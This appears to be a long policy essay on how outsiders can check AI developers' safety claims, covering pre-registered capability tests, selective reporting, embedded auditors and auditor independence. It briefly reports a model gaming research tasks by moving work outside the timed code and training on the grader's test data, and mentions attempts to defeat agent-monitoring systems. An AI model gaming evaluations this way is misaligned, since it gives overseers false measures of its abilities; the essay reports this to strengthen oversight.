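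Now suppose the developer runs the test ten times, with fresh assignments and slightly different prompts each time, and publishes only the lowest count. The chance that at least one of the ten tests wrongly clears the stronger model is

$$1-0.95^{10}\approx 0.40.$$

An outsider might initially think there is a 10% chance that the model is the stronger kind and a 90% chance it is the weaker kind. A reassuring result from a single registered test should lower the 10% to about 0.6%. The lowest of ten results, reported without the other nine, should lower it only to about 4%.

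Developers rarely have ten fully independent tests. More often they have ten ways of analysing the same runs, whose errors overlap, so the chance of a false clearance is below 40%. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculated the effect of such overlap when a developer privately tests several variants of a model and submits the best. In their examples, 27 similar variants needed the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how similar they were.

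A developer can select against its own interests by always publishing the most worrying result. In its April tests of biological skills, Anthropic ran the automated tasks on several snapshots of Mythos Preview, including one without safeguards, and reported the highest score for each task. This rule produces more false alarms. The weaker model in the example has a 4% chance of completing five or more assignments in one test, but a 36% chance of doing so at least once in ten tests. The developer should allow for this increase when it sets the threshold.

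### Selective reporting in AI benchmarks

Developers have already selected results in this way on public rankings, where they want a high score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a handful of companies could test several private variants on Chatbot Arena, a leading public ranking of AI models, before a release and withdraw scores if they wished. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks.

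A ranking can be unreliable even without selection, because the test may have too little data to separate the models. Yang and Chen examined 394 claims on the Open LLM Leaderboard that a model was better than the one ranked just below it. In 391 cases, the gap was not statistically significant, even assuming no selection. By their calculation, a third-place model's claim would no longer hold if its developer had secretly tested as few as three variants. A registration therefore has to fix the amount of data as well as the analysis.

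Developers would usually prefer a low score on a test for dangerous abilities. There is less evidence of selective reporting on these tests. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological skills, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) warn of reports that cover only models with safeguards already in place. Such models look less dangerous than they would if somebody got around the safeguards. They say other tricks from public rankings, such as testing many variants, might spread to safety tests in future.

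### What a registration has to fix

The table shows what a developer might register for the test with 20 assignments. The entries are illustrative.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | The snapshot in internal use on April 7, with safeguards removed |
| Tasks | 20 assignments drawn at random from a pool of 60, each about a week's work for a researcher |
| Capability elicitation | Standard internal tools, up to 80 hours of staff time improving prompts on practice assignments, and up to $5,000 of computing per run |
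| Number of runs | One per assignment |
| Exclusions | Only runs that a hardware fault interrupts, which staff repeat once |
| Grading | Two research managers, who see the model's reports mixed with reports by people |
| Cheating | Count cheating runs as failures, then as successes. If the two counts fall on opposite sides of the threshold, the test is inconclusive |
| Threshold | The claim survives if the model completes 4 or fewer and fails if it completes 5 or more |
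| Decision | If the claim fails or the test is inconclusive, the system card says so, and wider use of the model waits until an outside reviewer has examined the runs |
| Reporting | Every run of these assignments on any version, including pilots and abandoned runs |

The entry on capability elicitation prevents a developer from getting a low score by making little effort. Anthropic's 190-fold and 427-fold results for the same model show how much tools can matter. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of problems in AI evaluation, notes that small changes in prompts or formatting can significantly affect performance. METR believes prompts and task wording also influence how often models cheat, so the registration should include the exact text of both.

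Evaluators don't agree on how to treat cheating. METR normally counts it as failure, whereas Anthropic excluded runs with cheating from Mythos Preview's scores on its automated research tasks. Excluding those runs matters little if the developer reports the model's best honest run out of many, but it can change an average a great deal, as METR's 71-hour figure shows. Counting cheating as failure also makes a model look less capable, so it is the less cautious choice when testing for danger.

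The duty to report every run will be the hardest for outsiders to check. Someone inside the company could compare the reported runs with its computing logs. The registration should also list any runs whose results staff have already seen, because developers test early snapshots throughout training and may have a good idea of the result before they write the plan.

### Public, sealed and third-party registration

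With public registration, the developer posts the plan in a registry that dates it, so anyone can later compare the plan with the report. But publishing the assignments could spoil the test, because they may end up in a model's training data. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* describes a 2023 check in which GPT-4 regularly solved easy programming problems from a competition website only if they had been added before September 5, 2021. Some plans would also reveal hazardous details or unreleased techniques.

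With sealed registration, the developer publishes only a commitment to the plan, made with a hash function as for the list of transcripts. It reveals the plan after the test, which keeps the assignments secret until then. The developer should announce an opening date along with the commitment. Otherwise, it could leave the plan sealed forever if the result is unwelcome.

With third-party registration, the developer deposits the plan with an outside body, such as a government AI institute. That body can object to vague wording before the test and report afterwards whether the developer followed the plan, but outsiders then have to trust it. McCaslin and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement for sensitive details in general, in which the published report includes a statement from the third party.

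A developer can combine the three by publishing the threshold and the decision rule, which seldom contain secrets, sealing the assignments, and giving an outside body the full plan.

Two proposed standards would at least tell readers whether a developer had registered anything. The STREAM checklist covers the exact model version, the number of runs and what results would falsify the report's conclusions. It also covers whether the developer registered those falsification conditions in advance. A developer could apparently report that it had not and still satisfy that item, since the standard concerns the quality of the reporting, not of the tests. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) calls for a publicly verifiable plan, made before anyone builds the evaluation, that states its scope, intended claims and criteria for selecting or excluding tasks.

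### Evidence from medicine and psychology

Other fields have used registration long enough to show some of its effects. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later (8%). Research teams had registered all of the later trials before publishing them, but none of the earlier ones.

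Kaplan and Irvin caution that this comparison can't show that registration caused the fall. Ordinary heart care was also improving, which makes it harder for a new treatment to improve on it, and the institute became more involved in designing trials. They ruled out one alternative explanation, that treatments in later trials faced a harder test because they were compared with effective drugs instead of placebos, since the share of trials using placebos hardly changed.

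More persuasively, 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some heart-related measure other than the main outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome after seeing the data, they might have reported success about as often as the earlier researchers did.

Some psychology journals accept registered reports, where they review a study's plan and decide whether to publish it before the results exist. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. Researchers may choose registered reports for riskier hypotheses, so the format may not explain the whole gap. The format also removes two biases at once, since authors can't adjust the analysis and journals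 can't reject a paper for a disappointing result.

Registration without that promise of publication seems to do less. When researchers matched 193 pre-registered psychology studies with 193 similar unregistered ones, the average share of positive results was almost the same, at 69% and 68%. The registered studies were better planned, however, with a median sample of 216 people compared with 116.

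An AI developer that registers a test and then decides whether to publish the result is in the same weaker position as those 193 studies. To match a registered report, it would have to promise to publish the result whatever the outcome, and give an outside body the right to publish it if the developer doesn't.

### Switched outcomes and amendments

Researchers often depart from their registered plans. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. Of the 67 trials, 58 had at least one discrepancy that called for a correction. The trials' researchers reported 76% of the planned main outcomes correctly and added 365 new outcomes without saying they were new. Goldacre's team sent the journals a letter about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. Two journals rejected every letter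 they received, although all five had endorsed the reporting rules that the trials broke.

*Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) combined results from dozens of earlier checks and estimated that 29% to 37% of studies change a main outcome between registration and publication. Many of the checks didn't record whether studies disclosed the change, so some may have done so. A more recent analysis, *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes*, found major changes in 76 of 285 (27%) gastroenterology and hepatology trials.

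These changes tend to make the treatment look better. Chen, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome*, found that 130 of 389 trials had changed a main outcome, and that those trials reported effects 16% larger on average. The difference nearly disappeared when they left out trials that compared more than two groups, so its size is uncertain. Of 559 published trials, they also had to exclude 92 that were registered only after they finished and another 74 whose main outcome was described unclearly or not at all.

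In medicine, study plans were public, but for years most readers never looked at them. An AI developer should therefore name in advance the person who will compare the evaluation report with the registered plan.

Some changes are legitimate. While testing Mythos Preview, Anthropic found a bug that had limited models to 200,000 tokens of text at a time even when they could handle a million, which could have made a model look weaker than it was. It retested Opus 4.6, published updated scores and reported that its earlier decisions still stood. Goldacre and colleagues counted openly declared changes as correct reporting, because researchers often have good reasons for them.

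An amendment log makes changes to the registered plan easy to judge. Each entry should give the date, the change, the reason, and which results staff had seen by then. If they had seen any results from the test, the developer should report the outcome under both the old rule and the new one. The developer should also keep every version of the plan, because if staff quietly update it to match the results, the final version will show no discrepancies with them.

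### When the model passes

A developer can follow a registered plan exactly and then decide that the test no longer matters. The clearest case is Anthropic's suite of automated research tasks, for which Anthropic had set thresholds expressed as hours of skilled human work. Mythos Preview then cleared all the four-hour and eight-hour thresholds and two of the three 40-hour ones. It sped up one program 399-fold, and a 300-fold speedup counted as equivalent to 40 hours of work. Anthropic left the results out of its decision and relied mainly on its officer's judgment.

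Anthropic had used the tasks only to rule danger out, so it would be partly unfair to Anthropic to conclude, as a sceptic could, that developers will honour a threshold only until a model crosses it. The drawback of using the tasks this way is that no result could have shown that a model was over the threshold.

METR also had to rely on judgment about Sol, although it had no commercial interest in the model. None of its three figures was robust, so it used benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art and would not enable fully automated AI research. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that Sol did not reach even the lower of the company's thresholds for AI self-improvement.

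A developer can register a successor test before the current one saturates. For example, Anthropic could have announced that once a model cleared half of the 40-hour thresholds, it would run the 20 research assignments within a month and treat the result as its main evidence. Without such a plan, a developer chooses its next test when it may already know which tests the model fails. In the same system card that played down the old suite, Anthropic introduced a new measure of how much faster its capability index was rising. The result depended heavily on where the analysts placed the bend, the point where growth sped up. If the company had registered a rule for placing the bend and the ratio of new to old growth rates that would count as alarming, outsiders could have read the result as a pass or a fail. But a successor test may not be ready in time, and it may saturate within months.

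A developer can prepare for its tests saturating by registering a default decision in advance. If no current test can show that a model is under the threshold, the developer will treat the model as over it until someone produces better evidence. At present, a developer whose tests have saturated can carry on as before. Under the default, it would face a delay, which gives it a reason to build harder tests early.

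This default will produce false alarms. If 10% of the models in this position are over the threshold, it will be wrong nine times out of ten. That is a reason to choose a modest default, such as an outside review before wider use, over an automatic halt to development.

Nothing forces a developer to keep its default either. Since adopting a new version of its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, Anthropic has put less emphasis on whether particular tests rule a threshold in or out. A registered default would not have prevented that change, but it would have let outsiders point to the specific promise the company was dropping. Registering a successor test and a default answers perhaps half of the sceptic's objection. It can't supply evidence where no good test exists, but it stops a developer from treating missing evidence as clearance.

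### Risky predictions and unplanned discoveries

Registration works well when an insider can turn a hunch into a prediction that could easily prove wrong. If an officer writes "at most 4 of 20" before the runs and turns out to be right, outsiders have a reason for confidence that they wouldn't have if the officer had given the same number afterwards. They don't need to know how the officer arrived at it. Other staff can forecast the result at the same time, which adds to their own track records.

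A registered plan cannot list problems that nobody expects. Mythos Preview cheated on Anthropic's research tasks in two ways that the company had not seen before on those tasks. In one task, it moved the computation outside the part of the program that the test timed, so the timed part only looked up the answer. In another, it found the grader's test data and trained its forecasting model on them. Staff discovered both because they checked the transcripts for problems in general rather than for a registered list.

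A fixed plan also hinders skilled probing. Anthropic has outside experts, known as red teamers, explore whether a model could help with biological weapons. Those who tested Mythos Preview found that it over-engineered its plans and was poor at telling feasible plans from infeasible ones. Experts reach findings like these by following up on odd answers with new questions, which a script written weeks earlier would not allow.

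Developers can do both registered and exploratory work if they label which is which. An unplanned finding should be enough to raise concern about a model at any time, but not enough to clear it. For example, if red teamers suspect that a model can't tell good experimental plans from bad ones, the developer can register a test in which the model ranks 30 new sets of plans, and see whether the weakness is still there.

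## What an embedded auditor examines and can attest

Registered tests, transcripts and surveys cannot capture all the evidence behind a developer's judgment. One earlier claim about Mythos Preview was that staff had spent at least two months trying to fix factual errors in the model and its predecessors, without halving their frequency. The evidence for this is in task trackers, abandoned code and the memories of a few engineers, and no developer will publish all of that. An embedded auditor can examine it and issue an attestation, a signed statement of the evidence examined and the conclusion it supports.

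### The work in order

1. Agree the claim and the criteria. Financial auditors compare a company's accounts with published accounting rules. No such rules exist for deciding whether a model is "close" to replacing a researcher, so the auditor and the developer have to write down what evidence would support the claim and what would sink it.

2. Obtain access, and list in writing what is off limits. The developer will ask how the auditor keeps secrets. METR (2026) sorts what it learns into six confidentiality levels, from public to information that only a small group inside the organisation may see.

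3. Interview staff. The auditor should choose most of the names, some of them at random, and ask each person who disagrees with the official view. Employees show outside researchers their blind spots, as Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

4. Use the model, for the auditor's own work as well as for tests. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot exercise on the risks of AI agents inside companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models.

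5. Read the records. If an engineer remembers two months of work on factual errors, the task tracker should show it.

6. Test the developer's evidence by rerunning an analysis, rescoring a sample or attacking a safeguard. METR (2026) reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. They found a number of new vulnerabilities, which they might well have missed if they had only read the documentation.

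7. Write the conclusion, with the auditor's confidence and the best evidence against it, and show the draft to the developer. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommend that companies get a structured chance to correct factual errors without undue influence on the conclusions.

8. Settle redactions, using the categories from step 2. In the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR could state that no redacted information had mattered to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. It could not say that about its November report on Anthropic.

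9. Publish, and name the events that will end the attestation's validity, such as a new version of the model.

The order is looser in practice, because an interview may reveal a record that nobody had listed.

### How much access an evaluator needs

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: the model, information about it, and time. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send prompts and read the responses. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. White-box access gives the evaluator full access to the model, including the ability to train it further.

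More access mainly reduces false negatives, where the evaluator misses a dangerous ability the model has. An evaluator who can test only the public version may mistake a safeguard for a lack of ability. Internal test results help the evaluator decide where to look. With more time, the evaluator can debug and repeat a test that went wrong, but Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

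The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to give evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define the term. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access. Black-box access with little information might be enough for a minor update. They would reserve white-box access with comprehensive information for cases such as a step change in capabilities or a release that depends on the evaluation's result.

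Their scheme covers tests of dangerous abilities, but an auditor checking an insider's judgment also needs contact with people and their work. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes METR's view that outside experimenters should ideally have about as much access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

Developers have reasons to hesitate before embedding an auditor. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, though the key only covered public models and METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. Charnock and colleagues raise a subtler risk, that evaluators who review several companies may inadvertently carry tacit knowledge from one to another. A non-disclosure agreement can stop an auditor from repeating a number, but it is much less able to stop them from drawing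 on what they know about which approaches are dead ends. This risk grows as an embedded auditor learns more about the company, which is also what makes the auditor useful.

### Learning to judge for oneself

Harry Collins found that the scientists he studied learned to build lasers from people who had built them, not from papers. An embedded auditor learns about a model in the same way, from people who work with it. Suppose that in the first week the auditor asks a model why an experiment failed and accepts its plausible diagnosis. An engineer at the next desk asks whether the model actually ran the failing case, and it turns out that it didn't. By the fifth week the auditor checks this first and has a fair sense of how often such diagnoses are wrong. A written summary saying that the model sometimes guesses would not have taught the auditor when to be suspicious.

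The developer can measure whether this learning has happened. Before each batch of 20 assignments, the auditor and several insiders separately predict which ones the model will complete. If the auditor gets 12 right in the first week and 17 in the sixth, while the insiders get about 18 each time, the auditor has probably learned much of what the insiders know. Collins, a sociologist, tested his own knowledge of gravitational-wave physics differently. He and a physicist answered the same technical questions, and specialists who read both sets of answers could not reliably tell which were his.

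An auditor should not rely on Collins's test of whether someone can talk like an insider, because a person who passes may have absorbed the insiders' mistakes too. Predictions of how the model will do on assignments are safer because they can be checked against the results. An auditor should also write down first impressions of the model before spending long with the staff.

All this takes time, and an auditor who delegates the reading is again judging from summaries. Anthropic's staff had used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the April decision. According to Mother Jones, the three outsiders who investigated OpenAI's agents after the attack on Hugging Face had only six days on site and had to leave much of the reading to error-prone AI assistants.

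A longer stay can give an auditor more evidence, as METR's eleven weeks of work at Anthropic in the autumn show. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, The Indian Express reports. According to Infobae, METR treated those answers as very weak evidence because staff had put little effort into them and an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the company's. It gave more weight to benchmark scores, including those of models that nobody outside the company had seen. Anthropic's latest system card at the time had put the acceleration at 1.7 times, and the newer models raised the estimate to 1.9. thezvi notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration beforehand, so the evidence inside the company seems to have changed the team's view.

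### METR's review of the February risk report

METR's earlier review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report can be followed step by step because METR published the dates and graded each claim separately. Anthropic had concluded that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field.

On March 6, Anthropic gave a small team at METR a confidential supplement. It contained an internal review of the risk report, some results from Anthropic's monitoring for faster AI research, the questions from the staff survey, and details of the follow-up. The team could discuss these with Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel. The team also had material from a previous review, including answers to more than two dozen questions about an earlier risk report.

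METR's finished review itemises its disagreements. Each item identifies a problem with either the reasoning or the information provided, and METR grades it as minor, significant or critical. A critical issue is severe enough to make METR significantly disagree with the key conclusion. METR sent Anthropic a draft list of disagreements on March 25, a full draft on April 14 and two versions of the review on April 27, then published its findings on May 8 (METR, 2026). Anthropic could veto publication, but it redacted nothing.

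In the original version, METR assessed the risk report as it stood on April 27. In the updated version, METR assumed that Anthropic would make two corrections to its account of the staff survey, and therefore removed one significant issue and one minor one and described both in an appendix. Publishing the differences lets readers see what Anthropic got wrong before an outsider objected. But METR was then assessing a document that did not yet exist, so an auditor who uses this method should later publicly confirm that the corrections appeared.

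METR picked out five claims as pillars of Anthropic's argument:

| Anthropic's claim | Quality of the reasoning | METR's view of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not at, or very close to, full automation of research in key fields. | Significant issues | Agree |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for the time being. | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from automated research is very low. | Significant issues | Agree |
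| The risk would also be very low if all developers had similar models and practices. | Sufficient | Agree |
| If Anthropic becomes less confident about the first claim, its risk reports must become more comprehensive. | Sufficient | Agree |

METR agreed with the first and third claims but was uncertain about the second, which Anthropic needed to get from the first to the third. A model might dramatically speed up AI research without fully automating it, and that could be dangerous too. Anthropic had also treated AI research as an early warning for other fields, such as weapons research. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument, and it had not investigated the point deeply because it lacked the expertise.

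In its review, METR agreed that the risk was very low but found that the evidence in Anthropic's report, chiefly a staff survey with several flaws, was not enough to establish this. Anthropic also sent material in correspondence, including examples of the model's mistakes, which moved METR closer to agreement, but METR still needed outside evidence from its own tests and months of public use. Without that evidence, METR would probably have asked for much more information and graded some issues critical if the answers were inadequate.

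A single verdict of "agree" would have been true, but readers would have mistaken it for approval of the method. The method mattered more than the verdict on Opus 4.6, which was already in public use. Anthropic's next major decision concerned Mythos Preview, which METR's review expressly did not cover. Anthropic had withheld that model from general release, so nobody could cite months of uneventful public use as evidence. An auditor who has to sign off before a model's release never has such evidence.

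The same split appeared in a later METR review, which thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* covers under the heading "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low".

The February review is a limited model for embedded auditing because METR worked mainly from documents and messages. These let METR check Anthropic's reasoning, but they could hardly give it the experience that the survey answers were based on.

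### How much assurance a signature gives

International auditing standards distinguish three kinds of engagement, which let auditors make different statements. In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the client and the auditor agree on a list of checks, and the auditor reports the result of each without drawing a conclusion. In a limited assurance engagement, auditors do enough work, largely by asking questions and looking for anomalies, to state that nothing they found suggests the claim is wrong. In a reasonable assurance engagement, the auditor does much more testing against independent evidence, then gives an opinion that the claim is right in all important respects, with high confidence but no guarantee.

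Applied to the claim about factual errors, the three sentences might be:

- "We found 214 entries about factual errors in the task tracker, the first dated January 12."
- "Nothing came to our attention to suggest that staff spent less than two months on the problem."
- "In our opinion, staff spent at least two months on the problem."

Limited work is more likely to miss a false claim, so a clean result from it should reassure an outsider much less than one from more thorough work. A hurried reader could overlook this difference and mistake the second sentence for the third.

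METR's "agree" is worded as a positive opinion, but METR had not done anything close to a full inspection inside Anthropic, and much of its confidence came from other sources. A financial auditor with the same access would probably have offered limited assurance at most.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. At the first, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. In January 2026, they considered this the peak of current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for all developers of leading models. The second level requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements. It also covers the company as a whole, including how it uses models internally and makes safety decisions, and they want the most advanced developers to reach it soon. At the third level, auditors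 assume still less, and at the fourth they can rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues consider neither the third nor the fourth level feasible yet.

Higher levels on this scale better protect outsiders against a developer that hides things, but an officer who sincerely overlooks a problem could still pass at the fourth level. Catching such an error depends on the auditor's skill and on what anyone knows how to measure. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make results informative beyond the specific settings tested.

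### A sample attestation

The example below concerns the claim about factual errors. All the details are invented.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Claim | Before April 7, 2026, staff had spent at least two months trying to reduce factual errors in this model and its predecessors, and had not halved their frequency. |
| Scope | Two auditors worked on site from April 13 to May 22. We did not examine work by contractors. |
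| Evidence seen | The task tracker, the related code changes, and 200 research sessions that we drew at random, half from January and half from March. We interviewed 9 of the 11 engineers involved and used the model for 60 hours each. |
| Evidence refused | The developer withheld the training data for one of three attempted fixes as a trade secret. Two engineers declined to speak to us. |
| Our tests | We found factual errors in 31 of the January sessions and 26 of the March sessions, a fall of 16%. The 95% interval runs from a fall of 46% to a rise of 30%. |
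| Conclusion | In our opinion, the claim is correct. |
| Confidence | 85%. Our main doubt is that the fix we could not examine may have worked on a version we did not see. |
| Our own judgment | We believe these errors will be hard to remove with better prompts. This is an impression from using the model, and we cannot document it. |
| Validity | This statement lapses when the developer changes the model or finds a fix that halves the errors. |

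The row on the auditors' own judgment is unusual, but it keeps readers from giving an impression the same authority as the counts above it. The statement also doesn't address whether the model can replace researchers. Staff's failure to fix factual errors is one reason to think it can't, but the auditors have not said so.

### The September pledges and what followed

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company as the first step of a plan to slow AI development. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access". At the end of the month, six companies signed the White House accord, committing to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

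Anthropic first named the consultancy Accenture, whose specialist AI business Faculty would lead the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture were already business partners. On October 15, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had moved in. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that they received desks, company equipment and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages staff to talk to them as they would to a colleague working on similar risks. The arrangement excludes a few categories, including model architecture, though Anthropic says it will generally try to share that when the stakes justify it.

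Anthropic has three tiers of evaluators, and METR is so far the only one in the highest, UA.News reports. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can publish without approval. Those in the lowest, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need permission to publish.

OpenAI has moved more slowly. In October it fired three employees who, it said, had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If he is right, an auditor at OpenAI will learn less from interviews, regardless of what the contract allows.

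On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months assessing whether its models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. OpenAI says it will share resources including source code, training data and discussions with engineers where an evaluation needs them, according to a statement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

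This access is useful but narrower than an employee's. Von Arx notes that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's Slack and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If someone who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet. These restrictions make tacit grounds harder to examine, since much of what insiders know comes out in passing, from people nobody thought to list.

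Under the terms of Apollo's agreement, as quoted by thezvi, Apollo may publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, so readers at least know that a gap exists. But an engineer's sense that something is wrong with a model will rarely be something a company can attest to or an embedded auditor can prove.

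### Trusting the auditor instead

An auditor's attestation requires the public to trust the auditor. Outsiders could not inspect the grounds for the Anthropic officer's judgment, and they cannot inspect most of METR's grounds either. In the summary of its November report, reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR concedes that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine the evidence into one picture. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports some disagreements within METR's team. A second auditor could check METR's work, but the public would still have to trust that auditor.

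The exchange is still an improvement if the auditor would often have disagreed with a wrong conclusion. In an earlier example, an outsider began with a 10% chance that a model was over a threshold, and a reassuring report from the developer lowered it to 6.3%. An auditor who mostly repeats the company's account would endorse right and wrong conclusions equally often, so their endorsement would leave the chance at 6.3%. If the auditor instead endorses 95% of correct reassurances and only 40% of wrong ones, an endorsement lowers it to about 2.8%. A second endorsement from an equally good auditor would lower it to 1.2% if the two auditors' errors were unrelated, but auditors who learned about the model from the same engineers will share some errors.

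METR has given outsiders some reason to think it is the second kind of auditor. In May it called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, and in November it said the company's public report understated the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing that on her reading Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. METR has also worked inside several developers, so it can compare them, which one company's officer cannot do.

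An auditor, like an insider, can make its judgment easier to test by publishing forecasts that outsiders can score. When a team disagrees, it should publish each member's estimate, since a single agreed figure would hide how much the answer depends on who assessed the evidence. These measures don't remove the need to trust someone's judgment, but they give the public a record for assessing the auditor, which it lacks for most insiders.

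### Knowledge that stays with the auditor

An attestation can use richer evidence than any of the other procedures. The auditor can read the unredacted session, ask the engineer what happened next, and notice when the project lead hesitates before answering. Almost none of this reaches the reader, who gets a conclusion, a confidence level and a list of documents. Forecasts and transcripts provide less evidence, but outsiders can score the forecasts and argue about the transcripts themselves.

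The auditor's knowledge also goes out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can make a sound conclusion misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to expire automatically when the assumptions behind them fail. An auditor who knew Opus 4.6 well in March would have had to start learning again with Mythos Preview in April.

Embedded auditors have difficulty passing on what they learn, even within their own organisation. Clubic reports that METR's embedded team works in isolation, and that METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but most people at METR have to take the word of the six colleagues on the team. When one of the six leaves, written notes will convey only part of what that person learned. Their replacement would learn more by using the model alongside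 them for a few weeks.

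## Keeping the auditor independent

An attestation reassures outsiders only if the auditor would probably have refused to sign a false one. In the earlier example, the auditor endorsed 95% of correct reassurances and 40% of wrong ones, so its endorsement lowered the chance that a model was over a threshold from 6.3% to 2.8%. Suppose the same auditor now hopes for more work from the developer and signs half of the reassurances it would otherwise have refused. Its endorsement then lowers the chance only to about 4.6%, even though its skill and the evidence it has seen are the same.

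Before relying on an attestation, outsiders should ask who selects and pays the auditor, who can end its access, who approves publication, whether refusals become public, who is liable for a false statement, and whether the auditor's staff may later join the developer.

### Choosing and paying

AI developers currently choose their own auditors, which experts consider a threat to independence, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Developers defend this by saying they know who has the right skills and can bring them in quickly. But they can also avoid auditors known for refusing to sign off.

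Anthropic says evaluators should not own equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. However, Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one evaluation contract, but the joint business is a bigger worry. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

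METR relies on donors instead. It accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, and noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* confirms that METR took no payment from OpenAI for that work. In August METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But developers still supply the access and free computing credits that METR needs, and they could withdraw both.

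A third option is for developers to pay into a common fund, from which an independent body assigns auditors at a fixed fee. The cost would be modest. Kahn (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that AVERI, a think tank that promotes AI auditing, budgeted $13 million to employ 14 people for two years. That is about $460,000 per person per year, so a six-person embedded team would cost about $2.8 million a year, excluding computing costs. Brundage and colleagues want developers and policymakers to urgently explore such payment models, along with standard contract terms that would stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor.

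### What happened when Gujarat changed the rules

The best evidence on auditor selection and pay comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where many factories must hire a private auditor to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment on 473 plants, run with the state regulator. About half the plants, picked at random, kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the other half, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent engineers to repeat some of their measurements. In the second year, they also paid these auditors more for accurate readings.

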